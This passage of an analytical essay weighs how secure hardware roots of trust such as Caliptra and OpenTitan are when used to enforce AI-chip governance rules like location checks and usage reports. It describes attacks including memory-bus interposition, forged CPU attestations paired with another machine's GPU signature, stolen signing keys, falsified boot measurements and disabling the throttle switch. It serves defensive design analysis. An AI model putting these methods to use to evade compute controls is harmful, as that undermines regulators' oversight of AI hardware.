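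TEE.fail also supports the premise about size. Intel's earlier memory encryption for PCs was non-deterministic but covered only 512 MB. Intel gave up that protection to cover up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much. A root of trust needs so little memory that its designers don't face this trade-off.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to stop the attack on current chips. Intel restates in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. But CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra includes an attacker who probes the chip's external pins. A threat model for rules that have to bind the chip's owner must include at least this attacker.

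### A genuine signature from another machine

The same experiments show a risk in any rule that relies on a server's CPU to authenticate its GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a software kit for running applications in TDX virtual machines, some of which also use NVIDIA GPUs. A customer of such an application checks two attestations, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. The researchers forged the CPU's attestation and could then present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications passed NVIDIA's checks this way while running with no protection.

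The researchers report no attack on the GPU's key. The GPU's signature was genuine, but only the CPU's attestation had tied it to the machine in question, so better side-channel protection in the GPU's root of trust would not have helped.

A location check that relied on the server's network address could fail in the same way, because a server in a permitted country could pass on signatures from a GPU elsewhere. Timing the GPU's own signed replies would expose this. A usage report has no such safeguard unless the signed message includes everything that matters, such as the meter's identity and the random number from the current check.

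Since TEE.fail, some applications have started to require evidence that a CPU is in a trusted cloud provider's building, or to accept only listed CPUs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, traces similar advice to the paper on WireTap, an earlier attack that extracted an SGX signing key from a system with older memory in under 45 minutes. The WireTap paper recommended not letting arbitrary parties join a network as trusted nodes. Such restrictions make sense for a customer who trusts the cloud provider, but they don't help a regulator whose rule is meant to restrain the company that runs the building.

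### Whether one design gets better review

Public reviews support the claim that a widely used design attracts outside scrutiny. Outsiders have examined Caliptra's firmware and post-quantum core, and MJOLNIR, an AI system for finding bugs, is used for both Caliptra and OpenTitan. If there were several smaller designs instead, they would have to share the same few specialists.

However, this benefit mostly applies to the source code. Each chip maker produces its own layout, so a leakage test on one company's processor is weak evidence about another's. More review also doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the right step, as the long-lived flaw in Infineon's certified chips showed.

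Pooling reviewers on one block also helps less if the alternative is two blocks that an attacker would have to break. Suppose four reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently. If all four examine one design, the probability that its flaw survives is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If two examine each of two flawed designs, each flaw survives with a probability of 49%, so a chip with only one of these designs is worse off than if all four had reviewed it. But if the chip contains both designs and the attacker has to exploit both flaws, the probability that both survive is 0.49 × 0.49, also 24%.

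Real reviewers are not independent, because they share training and tools. The fourth reviewer of the same code will usually find fewer new flaws than the first, which favours dividing reviewers between two designs. But two designs that share code may also share flaws, so an attacker may not need to find a separate flaw in each.

### What a key of its own protects

Keys that differ from chip to chip limit the damage from a theft. By contrast, in Secret Network, a blockchain system that Chuang and colleagues also attacked, all the validators (the computers that run the network) shared one master key. The researchers extracted a different key from one machine's protected program and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

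But a key stolen from one chip can affect more than that chip's computing. The key that Chuang and colleagues took from one Intel machine could sign false reports on any number of others. A customer who checks only that a signature comes from any genuine processor would accept all of them. The thief is limited to one identity only if the remote party keeps a register of identities and notices when the same one appears twice.

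For a location check, the register would list each exported GPU, and an attacker could use a stolen key to hide one of them. For a limit on group size, even one stolen identity might be enough to connect a permitted group to a larger cluster. How many chips are at risk also depends on the chip maker, since a shared obfuscation key or a careless factory process would make every chip of a model easier to attack.

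### One break and every rule

The most obvious objection to keeping governance keys in one block is that a single successful attack could defeat every rule at once. On Intel's processors, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one certification key, so the theft of that key broke both. A GPU that used one signing key for its location, usage reports and links to other chips would have the same weakness.

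This matters more when one rule can still limit a violator who has defeated another. If a smuggler defeats a location check, a separate limit on group size could still prevent the smuggled GPUs from training a large model together, but breaking a block that holds the keys for both rules would remove both obstacles.

The usual reply is to derive a different key for each rule inside the same block, so that a thief who gets the location key can't sign usage reports. This protects against the theft of one derived key, but not of the Unique Device Secret or another secret high in the chain. It also gives little protection if all the keys pass through the same leaky circuit, because an attacker can reuse a measurement setup that worked on one key to extract the next.

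A shared block can also fail without an attack. Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip before the runtime firmware starts. According to CHIPS Alliance, if the chip sends more, attestation must stay disabled until the chip next starts from power-off. If every rule depended on attestation, a configuration error that exceeded this limit would interrupt all of them, and a chip designed to stop without a valid licence might stop unnecessarily.

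### One flaw in many makers' chips

CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt Caliptra's code unmodified. The planned uses for version 2 extend beyond processors to network cards, storage drives, memory modules and power supplies. A flaw in the shared source code could therefore affect products from many companies, and a government that discovered it could keep it secret and use it against all of them.

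Supporters of a common design can point out that companies would also share the fix for any flaw, and that flaws in secret designs spread too. Infineon's faulty code reached many products even though few people had seen it. Separate proprietary blocks might not add much diversity, because NVIDIA sells most AI accelerators, and a flaw in its own root of trust would affect most of the chips that governance rules target.

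A common design concentrates the risk of side-channel flaws in the source code more than the risk of flaws introduced when each company implements the chip. An unmasked step in the source code leaks in every chip that uses that version, though some chips are noisier than others. If a synthesis tool merges two shares, or two wires are too close together, the flaw may exist in only one company's product.

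### Hardware that nobody can patch

Firmware updates can't change ROM code or cryptographic circuits. This limit also applies to hardware outside small security blocks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. But if all governance keys depend on one fixed circuit, a permanent flaw in it affects every rule for the rest of the chip's life.

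In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that a poor choice could force owners to replace the hardware (NSA, 2026). The warning applies to equipment for US national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

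The warning had another reason besides quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

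Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can tell from this whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms. If it were, the consequences for chips would depend on their version:

- Caliptra 1.x has no post-quantum identity key, so its certificates would lose their only protection against forgery.
- Caliptra 2 also signs with ML-DSA. Remote parties could keep trusting it if they insisted on that signature.
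- The first OpenTitan chip can check post-quantum signatures on its boot code, but its hardened signing programs cover only elliptic curves and RSA.

There is some doubt about ML-DSA too. In separate work, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack is far from practical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards, which is much worse than earlier attacks. The attack matters in theory because it shows that the extra structure that makes these schemes efficient also gives an attacker something to exploit. The group expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten the standards. Otto quotes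 Anthropic as somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making schemes easy to replace. Caliptra 2 follows the first two, since it combines ECDSA with the largest version of ML-DSA. It doesn't follow the third, because its elliptic-curve core and Adams Bridge can't run a different signature scheme.

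A programmable coprocessor such as OpenTitan's OTBN is easier to adapt, but only to algorithms that fit in its memory. In production chips, that memory is too small for ML-DSA-87. NSA tells buyers to look for spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. A chip maker would have to pay for that capacity years before knowing which algorithms would need it.

A fixed block has a partial workaround. New firmware could create a key pair for a different signature scheme and have the chip's existing identity sign the new public key. Remote parties could record that key and stop relying on the old signatures. The new private key would probably be less secure, though, because the firmware would have to handle it in ordinary memory inside the block and compute signatures without masked hardware. This also has to be done before attackers can forge the old signatures, because after that they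 could endorse keys of their own.

### Going around the block

An attacker doesn't need a key if they can disconnect or override the circuit that slows or stops the accelerator. Waite and ml_sudo illustrate the general problem with the Maginot Line, French fortifications that held but that the German army bypassed.

If extracting a key cost $50,000 per chip and disabling the switch cost $5,000, countermeasures that doubled the cost of extraction would not make the licence scheme more secure, because attackers would still disable the switch. The money would be better spent on protecting the switch.

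Falsifying measurements is another way to bypass the block. CHIPS Alliance's threat table for Caliptra lists two attacks on boot measurements: changing them on their way to Caliptra, and having the surrounding chip send false ones. The table names a countermeasure for most of the other threats but leaves the space blank for these two, so a chip maker that wanted reliable usage reports would have to design its own protection against them.

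This objection is weakest for a location check, where the chip only has to sign a random number quickly enough and the owner has no switch or meter to bypass. Hardening the key therefore has the most direct benefit there.

### Who signs the firmware

Whoever can change the firmware in a shared block can influence every rule that depends on it. Regulators may fear that someone will weaken a rule, and owners may fear that a chip maker or its government will add a restriction or disable their hardware.

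Caliptra's firmware carries two signatures, one from the chip maker and one from the owner, so in principle neither can install new firmware alone. However, Caliptra normally takes the owner's public key from the firmware package itself. It requires a particular owner's key only if the chip has a fingerprint of that key in its fuses and reports it to Caliptra. Otherwise anyone can sign as the owner, although the attestation will show which key they used.

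The two signatures also protect less under governance than in an ordinary data center. An owner who wants to evade a rule will sign weakened firmware, so only the chip maker's signature can block it. Likewise, only the owner's signature can block a hidden restriction that the chip maker wants to impose. A thief with the chip maker's signing key could sell weakened firmware to every dishonest owner. CHIPS Alliance lets chip makers revoke a compromised signing key and switch to another, but an owner who benefits from the old key has no reason to cooperate.

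An owner could also use the veto to refuse an update that fixes a flaw or tightens a rule. A regulator could then reject attestations from old firmware or make new licences depend on the update. Either measure would put pressure on the owner without letting anyone install firmware secretly.

A third required signature, from a regulator or an international body, would prevent the chip maker and owner from weakening a rule together. It would also let the third party block urgent security fixes. A less drastic option is for the chip maker to sign the firmware and a different authority to sign licences or lists of permitted groups, each with a key that the firmware can use for only one purpose. The chip maker could still replace the firmware that enforces this separation, so remote parties would have to check the reported firmware version against public source code.

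### Two blocks that must both fail

A second block could offer a large gain if an attacker has to defeat both blocks and their failures are independent. If each block has a 10% chance of failing during the life of a scheme, the chance that both fail would then be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Reliability engineers often divide each block's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction b comes from causes that defeat both blocks together, such as a flaw in shared code or a broken signature algorithm. The rest comes from causes that affect one block at a time. The chance that both fail is then approximately:

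bp + ((1 − b)p)²

With p = 0.1 and b = 0.5, this gives 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 5%, so the second block roughly halves the risk instead of reducing it tenfold. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or b for any pair of roots of trust.

| Shared-cause fraction b | Chance that both blocks fail, if p = 0.1 | Improvement over one block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 5.5 times |
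| 0.25 | 3.1% | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 10% | None |

Even a small shared fraction removes much of the benefit. At b = 0.1, shared causes account for more than half of the remaining risk, so removing one of them would help more than making either block slightly stronger.

By the same calculation, one good block can be safer than two mediocre ones. If b is 0.5, two blocks are safer than a single block with a 10% risk only if each of the two has a risk below about 18%. If splitting the budget raised each block's risk above that, a single block would be safer.

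This assumes that the attacker needs both keys for the same purpose. If each block instead guards a different rule, the chance that both rules fail is still about 5%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05, or 15%. With a single block for both rules, each of these chances would be 10%. Spreading keys over several blocks therefore makes it less likely that every rule fails but more likely that at least one does. This is worthwhile if one surviving rule is still useful, but not if the scheme needs every rule to work.

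The formula models failures as accidents, but an attacker chooses what to attack and learns from each attempt. Someone who has built a laboratory to break one block will find the next one easier to break. In a governance scheme, the same owner may also have both blocks in a lab for years, a shared cause of failure that no design choice removes.

### Other ways to arrange the keys

The alternatives to keeping one key in one block differ in what an attacker gains from one successful extraction and in what the remaining protections have in common.

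| Arrangement | Gain from extracting one key | What the protections still share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all rules | Every signed statement from that chip | Everything | A single theft is enough |
| One key per rule, same block | One rule | Root secret, circuits and firmware | Little protection against a leak in a common circuit |
| Integrated and discrete chips both sign | None until the other key is also stolen | The owner's access, perhaps code and algorithms | The two chips need a secure pairing |
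| Two independent designs in one processor | None until the other key is also stolen | Package, power supply and chip maker | A second design to build and test |
| No secret on the chip | No key to extract | Stored public key and switch | Cannot prove which chip is answering |

Using separate keys in the same block is the least expensive option. It limits the damage if one key is stolen and lets the chip restrict how often each key signs. The governance keys could also have their own root secret, as OpenTitan's newer key manager allows. An attacker who learned one root secret could not then compute keys derived from the other, although the same circuits would still process both.

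Google already uses Caliptra together with a discrete Titan chip, so requiring both to sign would not need entirely new hardware. Both could sign the same random number, and the remote party would reject a reply with only one valid signature. An attacker would then have to extract keys from two physically different chips, one of them a large, noisy processor.

Pairing the chips is the difficult part. TEE.fail showed that a remote party can receive two acceptable attestations that don't belong to the same machine. The manufacturer could certify the two public keys as a pair, and each chip could include the other's identity in what it signs. CHIPS Alliance lists authentication to a discrete security chip among the uses of Caliptra's derived identities, so part of the mechanism exists. But an owner could still separate the two chips and connect them over a network. A strict time limit on a direct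 exchange between them would make this harder. Requiring both signatures also means a fault in either chip interrupts the check.

The second signature could come from the cloud provider instead of from hardware in the server. Rezabek et al. (2026) note that some providers already vouch for their machines: Microsoft Azure checks attestation evidence and issues its own tokens, and Google signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its cloud. The provider can keep its signing key in a well-guarded facility, out of reach of anyone who has only the server. This would help against a dishonest customer or a small operator who rents space, but not if the rule is meant to restrain the cloud provider itself.

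Putting two independent designs inside one processor would avoid the pairing problem, because they would be hard to separate. But they would share a power supply, package and factory, and the same chip maker would sign their firmware. Caliptra and OpenTitan would not be fully independent, because they share several blocks, though not the ones that handle Caliptra's identity keys. Using different signature algorithms in the two designs would remove another shared cause of failure.

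Having some chip makers adopt one design and the rest another would be much less useful. A flaw would then affect only some of the world's chips, but each chip would still have a single barrier, and a smuggler could buy the weaker kind.

Some rules need no secret on the chip, so they avoid the question of where to keep one. Examples are public-key licence checks, permanent bandwidth limits and on-site chip counts. Side channels can't defeat these measures, though on-site counts require access and staff. None of them can show a distant party that a particular chip is answering, so remote location checks and usage reports require a secret on the chip.
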